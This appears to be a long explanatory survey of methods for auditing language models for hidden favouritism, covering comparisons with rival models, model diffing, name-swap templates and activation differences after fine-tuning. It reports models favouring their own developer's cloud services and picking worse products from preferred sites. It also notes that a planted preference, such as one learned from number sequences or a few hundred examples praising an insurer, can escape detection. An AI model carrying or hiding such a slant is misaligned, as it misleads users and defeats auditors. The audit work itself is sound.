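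Gemini 2.5 Flash and Nova Pro tilt more when they work as agents, but little of the increase comes from seeing all ten tasks at once and picking one provider for everything. Catal and colleagues asked three models to write all ten files in a single answer, without tools. Gemini 2.5 Flash then used Google for 43.2% of the four core files, compared with 79.0% as an agent. Nova Pro used Amazon for 23.3%, compared with 70.0% as an agent. The study doesn't establish what causes most of the increase.

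Four of the ten files did unrelated jobs, such as translating or summarising text. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google in the first file, it chose Google 90.3% of the time in these four. A human programmer might also stay with one provider to avoid managing several accounts, so the researchers looked at scenarios in which the controls had also started with Google. In those scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed with Google 91.7% of the time and the controls 45.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed 48.9% of the time and the controls 46.5%, so ordinary consistency can explain its behaviour.

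Gemini 2.5 Pro's result in direct code depends on the choice of controls. It used Google in 23.8% of its code, about 5 points more than Grok and 10 points less than Mistral. Across every combination of the three controls, its tilt ranged from −10.0 to +4.8, while the six significant positive results stayed positive. An auditor who tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on direct code, with these three controls, would have concluded that it slightly disfavoured Google and missed the 16-point tilt in agentic work.

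Grouping two companies together can also hide a tilt. GPT-5.4 had almost no tilt towards Microsoft and OpenAI combined, because a tilt of +3.6 for OpenAI's own services nearly cancelled out one of −3.2 for Microsoft's Azure. Catal and colleagues warn that none of these results proves intent. Google's models may simply have learned from more of Google's documentation.

### Checking every provider

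VIBench measures only how much each model favours its known owner, but an auditor with no suspected beneficiary can apply the same subtraction to every provider. The next table shows the results for four of the models, using the overall rates that Catal and colleagues published for direct code.

| Model (developer) | Amazon | Google | Microsoft/OpenAI | All providers outside the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
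| Nova-2 Lite (Amazon) | −13.9 | +16.5 | −8.7 | +3.5 |
| Granite 4.0 H Small (IBM) | −11.3 | +13.5 | −9.9 | −3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus (Alibaba) | +2.8 | −12.1 | +0.5 | +10.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | −3.3 | −4.4 | −7.3 | +13.6 |

Amazon's Nova-2 Lite used Google in 44.7% of its code, compared with 28.2% for the controls. This tilt towards a competitor is almost as large as Gemini 2.5 Flash's towards its own developer. Few auditors would have listed Google among the companies an Amazon model might favour. IBM's Granite has a similar tilt, and the published rates don't explain either one.

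The last column could include a less obvious beneficiary. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose a provider outside the five in 31.0% of its code, compared with 17.4% for the controls. The 13.6-point difference could come from one company or many, so an auditor would have to split this category into individual providers before testing it.

An auditor who doesn't know the beneficiary can't choose comparison models that are sure to have no tie to it. One solution is to compare each model with all those from other developers, using their median rate instead of the average. If ten other models recommend a firm in 10% of answers and two recommend it in 40%, the average is 15% but the median is 10%. The median stays accurate as long as most of the other models don't share the favouritism.

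A model can differ greatly from others without favouring anyone. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories, such as a tree or a car brand, and measured how unlikely each model's answers were among the other models' answers. Microsoft's Phi-4 was by far the most unusual, partly because of mistakes such as giving "barometer" as a kind of weather. An auditor should therefore rank names by how unevenly models use them, rather than rank models by how unusual they are overall.

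### Tilts that every model shares

In the drug study, comparing the five models would have hidden the tilt they shared. When the controls share only part of a tilt, the subtraction leaves the rest:

measured tilt = the audited model's tilt − the controls' average tilt

If a model gives a brand 20 points more than it deserves, but the control models give the brand 15 points too many, the comparison will show a tilt of only 5 points. An unbiased model in the same comparison will show a tilt of −15 and appear biased against the brand.

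Models agree often enough to seriously limit what a comparison can reveal. In the one-word census, Toyota made up 94% of answers to the request for a car brand, so a model that always said Toyota would hardly stand out. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer had at least an 80% share. The most popular answer was also the most frequent in ordinary text in only 14 categories, so models are not just repeating the most common word. If a program had chosen answers in proportion to their frequency, the models' favourites would have had an average share of 12%, rather than the 63% that Parikh observed. The models' answers were also more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with comparable human data.

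A second study found the same agreement in recommendations. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models about 42 kinds of product and service. In some conversations the model was asked only to name a brand, and in others it was asked for a recommendation and then "Which one would you pick?" The most common brand differed between the two versions in 26 of the 42 categories, and models from different developers generally switched to the same new brand.

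| Category | Most often named | Most often picked |
|---|---|---|
| Running shoes | Nike | Brooks |
| Search engine | Google | DuckDuckGo |
| Browser | Chrome | Firefox |
| Airline | Delta | Singapore Airlines |
| Supermarket | Walmart | Aldi |
| Messaging app | WhatsApp | Signal |

The named brands are market leaders, while most of the picked ones are smaller brands with a specialist following. The models have ample information about the market leaders, so fame can't fully explain the picks. Brooks may be the better running shoe, or the models may have learned a shared preference in training, as Parikh's evidence on training stages suggests. Comparing the models can't distinguish these explanations, because the models would agree either way.

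The comparison did expose one preference that the models don't share. When Parikh asked for a recommended AI assistant, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of answers and other developers' models named it in 15%. That 77-point gap is far larger than any in VIBench. This preference did not extend to developers' other products. Google's models recommended Google search and Chrome less often than other developers' models did. Testing only some of a developer's products can therefore miss favouritism towards that developer. An auditor who had tested Google's models only on search engines and browsers would have found no favouritism towards Google, although Gemini 2.5 Flash strongly favoured Google's cloud services in VIBench.

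Favouritism shared by several models matters most when the beneficiary influences something many developers use, such as text on the web. Favouritism in one widely used model could also spread, because developers train new models on other models' answers and ratings. To detect shared favouritism, the auditor needs a reference from outside the group, such as product tests or models trained before it arose.

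### Asking a model to describe the differences

Counting how often a model mentions each name misses favouritism in what it says about each one. An auditor can score the answers for this, but only on qualities they have thought of. Model diffing searches for systematic differences between models without a list of things to check, and it can work from the models' answers alone.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave two models the same 1,000 prompts, taken from real conversations with chatbots. They then used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in four steps:

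1. It read each pair of answers and listed how they differed, for example that one gave shorter advice.
2. Software grouped similar differences from all the pairs, ignoring which model each one described.
3. Gemini summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "provides short and concise answers". The researchers discarded the group if neither model accounted for at least 65% of it.
4. Gemini judged whether each hypothesis held for 500 new pairs of answers, without knowing which model had written which.

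The last step matters because a model can always find some pattern in a pile of text. It gives two numbers for each hypothesis:

frequency = pairs in which the behaviour appears ÷ all pairs

accuracy = pairs in which the expected model shows it more ÷ pairs in which it appears

In one test, the researchers compared a small Qwen model with a copy trained on risky financial advice. The method produced the hypothesis that the copy gave unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. Such advice appeared in only 17 of 500 new pairs, but it came from the copy every time. A fair coin would land heads 17 times in a row about once in 130,000 attempts, so even a fairly rare behaviour can reveal a clear difference between models.

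The method failed in another test, which compared a Gemma model with a copy trained to assume that the user was a woman. It found only side effects of the training, such as shorter answers and more factual errors. The researchers later found that the copy had never expressed the assumption in its answers to these prompts, few of which gave it any reason to.

A bias towards an insurer could go undetected in the same way. If it affects 0.1% of ordinary prompts, about one of the 1,000 pairs will show it, and one difference can't form a group. Kempf and colleagues suggest choosing prompts that suit the behaviour of interest. For favouritism, this means asking many questions about buying, hiring, voting and investing, where somebody could gain from the answer.

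The summaries can also omit the beneficiary. Software might group "recommends Allianz" with "recommends Toyota" and "recommends Hilton", and Gemini could then summarise the group as "gives specific recommendations". This would be accurate but useless to an auditor trying to identify the beneficiary. The auditor could reduce this risk by asking Gemini to record which entity gains from each difference and keeping that name through the later steps.

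*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method with stricter statistics. The researchers sort prompts by subject. For each subject, they show a language model about 20 pairs of answers from the two models being compared, and it proposes one difference between them. Another model then scores new answers from 0 to 100 for how well they fit the description of each model, without being told which model wrote each one. If the scores don't separate the two models' answers after a correction for the false discovery rate, the researchers reject the difference. Proposing and testing each difference costs about nine cents.

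To check the method, researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite secret instructions to adopt one of 36 personas and compared it with the same model without the instructions. The method described the persona correctly at least once in every run. On average, it did so from 65% of the unrelated subjects. Instructions in a prompt tend to have strong effects, so a bias from training might be harder to find.

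One of their tests on a real change to a model comes closer to finding an unexpected favourite. The researchers altered ten facts stored in a small Llama model, then compared it with the original. The altered model repeatedly mentioned Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union, and often described entertainers as politicians from those places. One of the altered facts involved Tirana, the capital of Albania, which probably explains part of this. The researchers hadn't set up the method to look for countries, and a standard test with yes-or-no answers had found almost no change. The repeated mentions didn't necessarily help Albania, but an auditor would likewise need to find a favoured country without knowing to look for it.

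A difference that passes the test may be only partly true. Pope and colleagues note that the proposed differences often combine several claims. For example, "writes shorter answers and favours Albanian companies" could pass because of the length alone, so the auditor should test the claim about Albanian companies separately.

### Choosing what to compare with

Rival models are the easiest reference to obtain, but they differ from the audited model in many ways that have nothing to do with favouritism. The model's previous version is much more similar to it. Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and found changes that Google had not documented, such as a rise from 0.7% to 13.9% in the share of answers containing a table. With few other changes between versions, auditors could easily spot a firm whose recommendations had doubled. However, the comparison would not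 reveal a favourite that both versions share. Developers also withdraw old versions, so auditors should save answers to a fixed set of questions while a version is still available.

The base model is the version before the developer trains it to act as an assistant. Comparing it with the finished model shows what the later training changed, but misses any preference learned from the original text. The base model also can't answer questions properly, so the auditor has to give it sentences to complete. When Parikh gave one the words "If you want a good web browser, I recommend", it continued with Firefox in 13 of 20 attempts. After "A well-known web browser is", it continued with Chrome in 10. The wording changed the answer, as it did for finished models, so the auditor needs sentences that closely match the original questions. Leading commercial developers rarely release their base models.

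Using all three references can show roughly when a tilt arose. In this invented example, the current model recommends a firm in 6% of its answers:

| Compared with | Firm's rate there | Measured tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Previous version | 5% | +1 |
| Base model | 2% | +4 |
| Rival models | 2% | +4 |

Most of the tilt was already present in the previous version but not in the base model, so the developer's later training probably caused it. If the base model had also recommended the firm in 6% of answers, the original training text would be the more likely cause. Comparing answers alone can miss changes that are still too small to affect them. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for these changes in token probabilities, as the section on weights and training data explains.

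### When the judge has the same tilt

Diffing relies on a model to find differences and judge them, and this judge may favour the same entity as the audited model. If both treat one insurer as the obvious choice, and the audited model recommends it while the control recommends another, the judge may report only that the control chose an unusual insurer. It may also report nothing, which would leave the auditor with a list of real differences that omits the most important one.

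There is some evidence that judges favour models related to them. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) studied models that rate descriptions of images. When four models built on Qwen rated one another, nine of the 12 ratings showed a positive bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a perfect score to one of its own descriptions that contained errors, while most other judges scored that description below their usual level.

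*Structured but Fragile* (2026) found no such bias when it swapped the names of four chatbots on cybersecurity plans they had written. Seeing its own name on a plan changed a judge's score by 0.0 on average. The two results are compatible, because a judge could respond to the style or content of a related model's work while ignoring the name on it. If so, hiding the models' names, as both diffing methods do, won't remove the bias.

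It is safer to use a judge model from a different developer than the models being compared. Kempf and colleagues compared the two Gemini versions using a third Gemini model as the judge, so a preference shared by all three would have been hard to notice. Using several judges from different developers would help, but it would not solve the problem of preferences that nearly all models share. Parikh cites earlier research in which judge models preferred the most common answers, which suggests that several judges could agree for the wrong reason.

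Auditors can avoid some of this by replacing every company's name with a label such as "Company 17" before the judge reads the answers. The judge can still detect that one model praises Company 17 more often, but its own bias toward the company is less likely to affect the result. Product names and other details may still identify the company. Auditors can also test the judge by inserting the same praise for different companies into sample answers and checking whether it flags the praise equally often for each. If the judge flags it for most companies but misses it for one, that company is worth investigating in the audited model too.

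## What does swapping one name for another in the same prompt reveal?

A name swap tests whether a firm's name itself changes the model's answer. Counts and comparisons between models can show that a firm comes up unusually often, but not that its name is the reason. In a name swap, the auditor writes a prompt with a gap, fills the gap with one entity's name after another, and measures how the answer changes. Nothing else in the prompt differs, so any change beyond the model's ordinary randomness must come from the name.

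The method comes from the résumé experiments that also inspired audits of online platforms. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. They randomly gave half the résumés distinctively white names, such as Emily Walsh, and the other half distinctively African-American names, such as Lakisha Washington. About one in 10 résumés with white names got a callback, compared with about one in 15 with African-American names.

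The experiment shows that the names caused this gap, but not what employers inferred from them. Bertrand and Mullainathan asked 30 people about each name and dropped names such as Jerome that few associated with the expected race. Because the names might also suggest social class, they compared each name's callback rate with the education of mothers who chose it, and found little relationship. Auditors of language models have the same problem, because a model's response to a company's name can depend on anything it has learned about the company.

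In other ways a model is easier to test than an employer. An employer who received one résumé under four names would notice, so the economists had to use different résumés and average over them. A model starts each chat afresh, so an auditor can put thousands of names into the same prompt.

Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, tested name swaps on software that rates how toxic a comment is, from 0 to 1. "I hate Justin Timberlake" scored 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" scored 0.69. The researchers then replaced a pronoun in each of a set of real online comments with the names of controversial public figures. On Reddit comments, some names raised the average score by more than 0.03 and others lowered it by almost 0.02. These shifts are small, but many comments scored close to the cutoff for being labelled toxic. The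 researchers estimated that adding a name could change the label on roughly 10% to 40% of the comments labelled toxic.

### Scoring every name in a register

*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) reports the largest audit of this kind. It tested 16 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with the names of 984 politicians, 1,200 companies and 228 countries and territories. Each type of entity had four tasks, such as judging whether a country's action was credible, and each task had about 1,000 templates, or sentences with a gap for the name. In one template, a country publishes an ambitious plan, but its funding claims collapse when partners ask for proof. The right label is "not credible" for any country, so a model that judged only the action described would treat every name alike.

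Testing one model in one language with one prompt format required about 9.9 million combinations of name and template. Across 16 models, three languages and four formats, the total was 1.9 billion.

The researchers gave each label a value and read the probability that the model assigned to it:

raw score = sum over all labels of (label's value × label's probability)

Suppose "credible" is worth 2 and "not credible" 1. If a model gives "credible" a 30% probability when the country is Sweden, Sweden's raw score is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.3. The next step compares this with every other country's score on the same template:

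normalised score = (raw score − average for all countries) ÷ standard deviation for all countries

If the average is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 0.05, Sweden's normalised score is +2. Averaging these scores over all the templates, and then over the four tasks, gives Sweden's overall score.

Each entity is compared with the average for the whole population, so the auditor needs a list of names but doesn't have to suspect any of them beforehand. Some name will always score highest, even if the model treats all of them almost identically. Dividing by the standard deviation also hides how large the differences are. If every country's raw score on a template fell between 1.200 and 1.202, the normalised scores would be as spread out as if the raw scores ran from 1.0 to 1.4. An auditor should therefore also report how far the probabilities moved.

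The table shows the highest and lowest overall scores, averaged over models, languages and formats.

| | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians | Jacinda Ardern +0.55, Alexei Navalny +0.50, Joe Biden +0.37 | Donald Trump −0.87, Silvio Berlusconi −0.63, Marine Le Pen −0.52 |
| Countries | Sweden +0.62, Denmark +0.60, Norway +0.58 | North Korea −1.26, Gaza Strip −1.01, Syria −0.91 |
| Companies | Google +0.82, Microsoft +0.69, Coca-Cola +0.64 | PDVSA (Venezuela's state oil company) −0.59, Zimbabwe Defence Industries −0.54, National Railways of Zimbabwe −0.38 |

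Politicians of the left and centre averaged +0.040, and those of the right and far right −0.052. Women averaged +0.075 and men −0.019. These two gaps may partly be the same one, since women make up 32% of the left-wing politicians in the register and 13% of the right-wing ones. Western countries averaged +0.277 and countries of the Global South −0.053. The gap was much smaller for companies, with Western ones averaging +0.045 and those from the Global South −0.023.

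Averaging over tasks can hide that a model favours a name in some tasks and disfavours it in others. Israel scored +0.149 on average in three tasks and −0.427 in the fourth, which was about breaches of international law. Financial companies did well when the models rated products and badly when they rated regulatory violations. An auditor looking for a beneficiary should rank the names within each task as well as overall.

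Larger models had stronger preferences, with scores an average of 0.105 from zero, compared with 0.076 for smaller ones. Elbouanani and colleagues also conclude that instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, reduces bias, but the evidence is weak. The average distance from zero fell from 0.432 to 0.346, a drop of only 0.086 standard deviations, and the researchers classify anything below 0.2 as negligible. Asking in Russian or Chinese weakened the preferences without reversing them. Russian entities even scored slightly lower in Russian than in English.

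OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote the templates, so the researchers checked them against real news articles, tweets, financial texts and fact-checked statements. They replaced the entity in each real sentence with every name in turn and compared the resulting scores with those from the templates. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.98 and were mostly above 0.8, which is good agreement. However, GPT-5.1 had also rewritten some of the real sentences to remove clues about the original entity, which may have made the two sets more alike.

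The templates are also less clear-cut than the method assumes. Even with the best prompt format, the models' average score for labelling company sentences correctly was 0.65, where 1 is perfect. Whether a delay implies a "low" or a "moderate" financial risk is partly a matter of judgement, and a name can change the answer. The researchers left out closed models such as GPT and Gemini because of cost, so the results don't show how the most widely used assistants treat these names.

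### Real brands against invented ones

An auditor can also swap a real name for one that no model has ever seen. *Incumbent Advantage* describes an experiment in which three commercial models chose from ten skincare products with the same price, rating, number of reviews and ingredients. One had a real brand name, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented names. A model that ignored names would have chosen the real brand about 10% of the time. The models chose it in all 670 trials.

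The researchers then had the models choose between a real brand and an invented one, varying the products' specifications and ratings. When the invented brand had clearly better specifications, the models picked the real one in only 3% of trials. When the specifications were identical, they picked the invented brand 6% of the time, but giving it a rating 0.1 stars higher raised this to 64%. The researchers estimated that an advantage of 0.075 stars would make the models equally likely to pick either brand.

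That estimate doesn't show how much the models differed. With an extra tenth of a star, the invented brand won 92% of the time with GPT-4o mini, 83% with Gemini and 22% with Claude. Its success rate with Claude levelled off at about 42%, so no rating advantage in the test led Claude to choose it more than half the time. Still, expressing a preference in stars or prices is useful because it shows how much the name is worth.

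The paper also reports that brand explained 1.2% of the variation in rankings and product quality 82.4%. These percentages depend on how widely the researchers varied quality. Among products of medium quality, the real brand still had a very large advantage, with an average rank of 1.5 out of 10 compared with 5.6 for the invented brands.

CeraVe won 670 times out of 670, but the models might have chosen any brand they recognised, so the result doesn't show favouritism in the sense that matters to an auditor. The paper argues against a general penalty for unknown names, partly because such small advantages overcame the effect, but a mild penalty would produce the same pattern. Comparing real brands with each other, as well as with invented ones, would be a better test.

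In their second study, which used five product pages, Monaco and colleagues changed the names on one page for each of 24 shopping questions and kept every other word. They balanced the order of the pages because a page ranked 0.27 positions higher when it came first than when it came last. With its true brand and product name, the page had an average rank of 3.21. The table shows how many positions it lost under other names.

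| Brand on the page | Product name | Positions lost |
|---|---|---|
| True brand | Invented | 0.14 |
| Better-known real brand | Invented | 0.20 |
| Less-known real brand | Invented | 0.25 |
| Invented brand | Invented | 0.44 |

Even a less-known real brand ranked 0.19 positions above an invented one, which is unlikely to be chance. The better-known brand's lead of 0.05 over the less-known one could easily be chance. The ranking seems to depend on whether the model recognises the brand, and further fame adds little. Using an invented brand and product lowered the ranking by between 0.24 positions (DeepSeek) and 0.57 (GPT).

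Famous brands came up more often in Monaco and colleagues' first study, where the models had to name brands themselves. Here the researchers supplied the brands, which could explain why the two results seem to conflict. A name swap measures how a model treats an entity once somebody has mentioned it. If a model favours a firm only by naming it more readily, a swap will miss this, but counting how often the model names each firm will reveal it.

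### Searching 10,000 names in two stages

Suppose an auditor has a register of 10,000 names and wants to try each in 200 templates. This takes 2 million calls to the model, nearly all of them for names that it treats normally. The auditor can make fewer calls by first trying every name in 20 templates, then trying only the 500 highest-scoring names in 200 new templates. The first stage takes 200,000 calls and the second 100,000, for a total of 300,000.

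The risk is that the favourite drops out in the first stage. Suppose its true score is +0.5, or half the standard deviation of a single template score. This is a little below the +0.57 of Toyota, which had the fifth-highest score of the 1,200 companies in Elbouanani and colleagues' audit. The average of 20 template scores varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1 ÷ √20, or about 0.22. If every other name has a true score of zero, a name needs an average above 1.645 × 0.22 ≈ 0.37 to be in the top 5%. The favourite's chance of passing is:

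probability of surviving = Φ((0.5 − 0.37) ÷ 0.22) ≈ 72%

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

A favourite that passes the first stage is almost certain to stand out in the second. With 200 templates, the standard deviation due to chance falls to 0.07, so a score of 0.5 is about seven standard deviations above zero. A strict correction for 500 names requires only 3.7. The second stage must use new templates, because many of the 500 names scored high in the first stage by luck.

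If the auditor instead divided the 300,000 calls equally, each name would get 30 templates. After a strict correction for 10,000 names, the test would detect the favourite only about 5% of the time. Extra calls in the first stage are a good investment:

| Templates in first stage | Names kept | Total calls | Chance that the favourite survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 300,000 | 72% |
| 20 | 1,000 | 400,000 | 83% |
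| 30 | 500 | 400,000 | 86% |
| 50 | 500 | 600,000 | 97% |

These figures are somewhat optimistic, because ordinary names don't all have a true score of zero. The gaps between groups of companies in the 1.9-billion-point audit imply that companies' overall scores have a standard deviation of about 0.11. With that much variation, the cutoff rises to 0.41 and the favourite's chance of surviving 20 templates falls to 65%. For one model and one task, the variation is probably larger, which would make the chance lower.

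The survivors will also include Google, Microsoft and Coca-Cola, which score highly in many models. To find a less obvious favourite, the auditor can estimate the score expected from each name's fame and rank the names by how far their actual scores exceed it, as with counts.

The calculation assumes that every call returns label probabilities. If the provider returns only the chosen label, each score is noisier, so detecting the same favouritism takes more templates. The number needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, so twice the standard deviation requires four times as many templates.

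### Searching by class first

The auditor could instead start with classes of entity, such as all firms from one country, in one sector or with one owner, and test individual names only in the classes that look favoured. This works well when the model favours the whole class, because averaging over many firms makes a small shared bias detectable. With 20 templates per firm, the average score of 200 firms typically moves by less than 0.02 by chance, even allowing for ordinary differences between firms, so a shift of 0.1 is easy to detect.

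The same averaging hides a single favourite. A firm with an extra 0.5 raises the average of its class of 200 by 0.0025, which is undetectable, so the auditor would discard the favourite along with its class.

Classes are more useful for adjusting scores than for deciding which names to test. Suppose a model marks down African railway companies by 0.4 but adds 0.5 to the score of one of them. That company's total is about +0.1, so it looks ordinary and will probably be dropped in the first stage. If the auditor subtracts the average for similar companies, its lead of 0.5 becomes visible. The subtraction also removes any favouritism towards the whole class, so the auditor should rank the names with and without this adjustment.

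An auditor testing for favouritism towards political parties can skip the first stage, because a parliament has only a few of them. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) attributed the same motions to different parties in the Netherlands, Norway and Spain and measured how a model's support changed. GPT-4o mini was markedly less supportive of motions attributed to right-wing parties in all three countries. Llama 2 7B, a small American model, favoured the Dutch farmers' party BBB, which few auditors would have suspected. These results don't show whether a model is reacting to a party or to its leader, so the auditor would need to swap politicians' names as well.

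### Names carry information

A model whose output changes with the name isn't necessarily biased. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should get very different scores. The Japanese power company TEPCO had one of the lowest scores in the 1.9-billion-point audit, probably because it ran the Fukushima nuclear plant.

Some responses to names look like good judgement. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, asked models to choose between research papers with equivalent content from different journals and conferences. The models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of comparisons when the papers were about health and in 19% when they were about computer vision. They picked the electronics retailer Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. An auditor who averaged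 over all subjects would have missed that the models chose each name more often where it was relevant.

One sentence may justify a different answer for one name, but a name that gains across hundreds of varied sentences probably has a general advantage. That advantage can still come from a deserved reputation. A stronger test is to put the relevant information in the prompt, so that the model doesn't have to infer it from the name. If the prompt gives a hotel's price, location, reviews and cancellation terms and the hotel's name still changes the answer, the change is less likely to come from information the model inferred from the name. Whether reputation is a fair reason for the remaining preference depends on the baseline the auditor has chosen.

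The objection that reputation explains the result is weaker for an obscure beneficiary. A model may rate Toyota highly because of its good reputation, but that can't explain an equally high rating for a firm with almost no public record.

### Swaps can produce implausible sentences

One template in the audit of countries describes blocked aid deliveries, mass displacement and worsening conditions in areas governed by the country named in the blank. This could be a news report about Syria, but if the blank is filled with Sweden, the model may rate the situation as less urgent because it obviously hasn't happened. That would raise Sweden's score without any favouritism towards Sweden. This template belongs to the task with the widest gap between the richest and poorest countries.

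Monaco and colleagues measured how much such a mismatch matters for brands. A page written for one real brand lost 0.08 positions when it carried another real brand's name, compared with the same page and invented product under the true brand's name. This difference could be chance, but the data are also consistent with a loss of up to 0.20. Models also didn't need to recognise a page for its name to matter. They guessed the brand correctly 38% of the time when shown a page without names, and the true brand's advantage was no larger on the pages they recognised more often.

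The mismatch is probably worse for countries than for shampoo brands. An auditor can reduce it by swapping names only between similar entities, such as banks of about the same size in the same country, and by removing templates that fit some of the names badly. If a name's lead disappears once those templates are removed, they probably caused it.

*Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022) found that rewording a template without changing its meaning could greatly change the measured bias. An auditor should therefore write templates in many different ways and resample them, as with prompts in a count, to check that a name's score doesn't depend on just a few templates.

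### Do short prompts predict real advice?

Choosing between "credible" and "not credible" is far from how people use an assistant. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) compared three standard short tests of gender bias with three realistic tasks, such as writing bedtime stories. Across seven models, results on the short tests didn't correspond to results on the realistic tasks. Khan and colleagues similarly found that models' stated preferences among outlets and shops often differed from their choices when comparing actual articles and products. Short templates may also lack whatever condition activates a narrow loyalty.

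The best reply is to swap names in realistic tasks. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, gave 12 models 4,822 requests for products, hotels and research papers. The models searched the web and chose from up to ten results at a time. To test whether an item's source site affected the choice, the researchers compared items from different sites that met the same requirements. A separate model judged whether each item met them, without seeing the sites' names. The researchers also reran each list with the items rotated through every position, so that no site benefited from appearing first.

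They then estimated a score for each site, taking into account which rivals it had faced, and used a false discovery rate of 5% to decide which sites a model preferred or avoided. Ten of the 12 models preferred Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia. All 12 preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target.

These preferences were strong enough to override quality. Song and colleagues compared pairs where one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the model chose exactly one of them. When the worse item came from a site the model preferred and the better one from a site it avoided, the model typically chose the worse item 68% of the time. With the sites reversed, it did so 2% of the time. When it had no clear preference about either site, it chose the worse item 19% of the time.

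Items from preferred sites may also have had merits that the listed requirements didn't cover, such as more detailed descriptions. To test whether the name itself mattered, the researchers kept each item's title and description and changed only the site it appeared to come from. In every model and every type of search, items did better with a preferred site's name than with an avoided one's. The name therefore affects what the models choose for users, though it may not explain the whole 68%. Giving the models information missing from the descriptions weakened the preference, which suggests that they had been using the site's name to infer that information.

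Realistic swaps take longer and cost more per answer, so they make a good third stage. An auditor could take the 20 strongest names from the second stage and put each into 500 full requests for advice, which would take only 10,000 answers. A name that leads in the templates but not in the advice may not matter to users. Testing only these 20 names wouldn't find a favourite that the templates had missed, so the auditor should also test a random sample of the discarded names.

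### A beneficiary outside the register

Swapping names can't reveal favouritism towards a name that nobody tries. Elbouanani and colleagues had GPT-5.1 list 20 companies for each combination of region and industry, and took their politicians from the people mentioned most in news articles. These are sensible ways to build a varied list, but they over-represent names that are already well known. A small new firm or a private person would almost certainly be missing.

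Auditors can still add names to the register between rounds of swaps, using those that come up in the model's free answers, in the code it writes or in a comparison with another model. Song and colleagues scored whichever sites appeared in the search results instead of using a register. But they had to pool the sites that appeared too rarely to score separately, so they could still have missed an obscure favourite.

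The auditor should also test each entity under several of its names. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when the prompt gave its name, but in only 53% when the prompt gave its handle on X, @apfactcheck. In a swap, the auditor has to decide which versions of a name to try, whereas counting names in answers only requires merging them.

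Invented names provide a useful baseline for private people, because a model should treat a person with no public record much as it treats somebody who doesn't exist. If the auditor adds a few hundred invented people to the register, the spread of their scores shows how much the model's treatment varies between names that don't refer to anyone in its training data. A private person who scores far above that range deserves a closer look. "Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?" found that employers called back applicants with white-sounding names more often than those with Black-sounding names. The invented names therefore have to resemble the real ones in apparent sex, ethnicity and age. Otherwise the auditor may mistake a similar bias in the model for favouritism towards one person.

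## Can the weights and training data show whom a model favours, and why?

An auditor with the model's weights can look for a beneficiary without first choosing names to test. They can record the model's internal activity as it processes text unrelated to any beneficiary, and check which names or themes appear in that activity. This is easiest when the auditor also has the model from before its latest training, because subtracting the earlier model's activity from the current model's removes most of what the two have in common.

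### Reading the subject of training from a model's activity

As a model reads, each of its layers turns every token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, changes these numbers. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that the change can reveal the subject of the fine-tuning even when the model is reading about something else. Their method has four steps:

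1. Give the original and the fine-tuned model the same 10,000 random texts and record the middle layer's activity on the first five tokens of each.
2. Subtract the original model's activity from the fine-tuned model's, and average the result over all the texts. The average keeps only what the fine-tuned model adds to everything it reads.
3. Turn this average difference into words. One way is to insert it into the model while it continues a simple pattern of repeated tokens, and see which tokens it predicts next.
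4. Add a magnified copy of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activity as it answers ordinary requests, which pushes the answers towards the subject of the training.

One of the test models had learned a preference for cats from training data that contained only sequences of numbers, so an auditor searching that data for mentions of cats would have found none. The third step produced tokens including "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". In the fourth, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with a line about "cozy cat coffee".

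The researchers then gave these results to an AI agent, which had to work out what each of 33 test models had learned. It identified the broad subject for 91% of them with at most five prompts. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39% with 50 prompts. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) translates activity differences directly into sentences. The sentences named the secret word that most of its test models had learned to hide, but the paper leaves models with an unknown training aim to future work.

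The 33 models were unusually easy to interpret. If every training document is about baking cakes, a model can improve its predictions slightly by making cake-related words more likely in every context, and this constant shift leaves the trace that the method detects. When Minder and colleagues added one ordinary web text for every ten training documents, the trace became much weaker. With equal amounts of both, the agent's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming only the general topic. Broad training of the kind that turns a base model into an assistant left little or no trace. Commercial developers train on many kinds of tasks, so a few hundred examples praising one insurer would probably be undetectable in the average.

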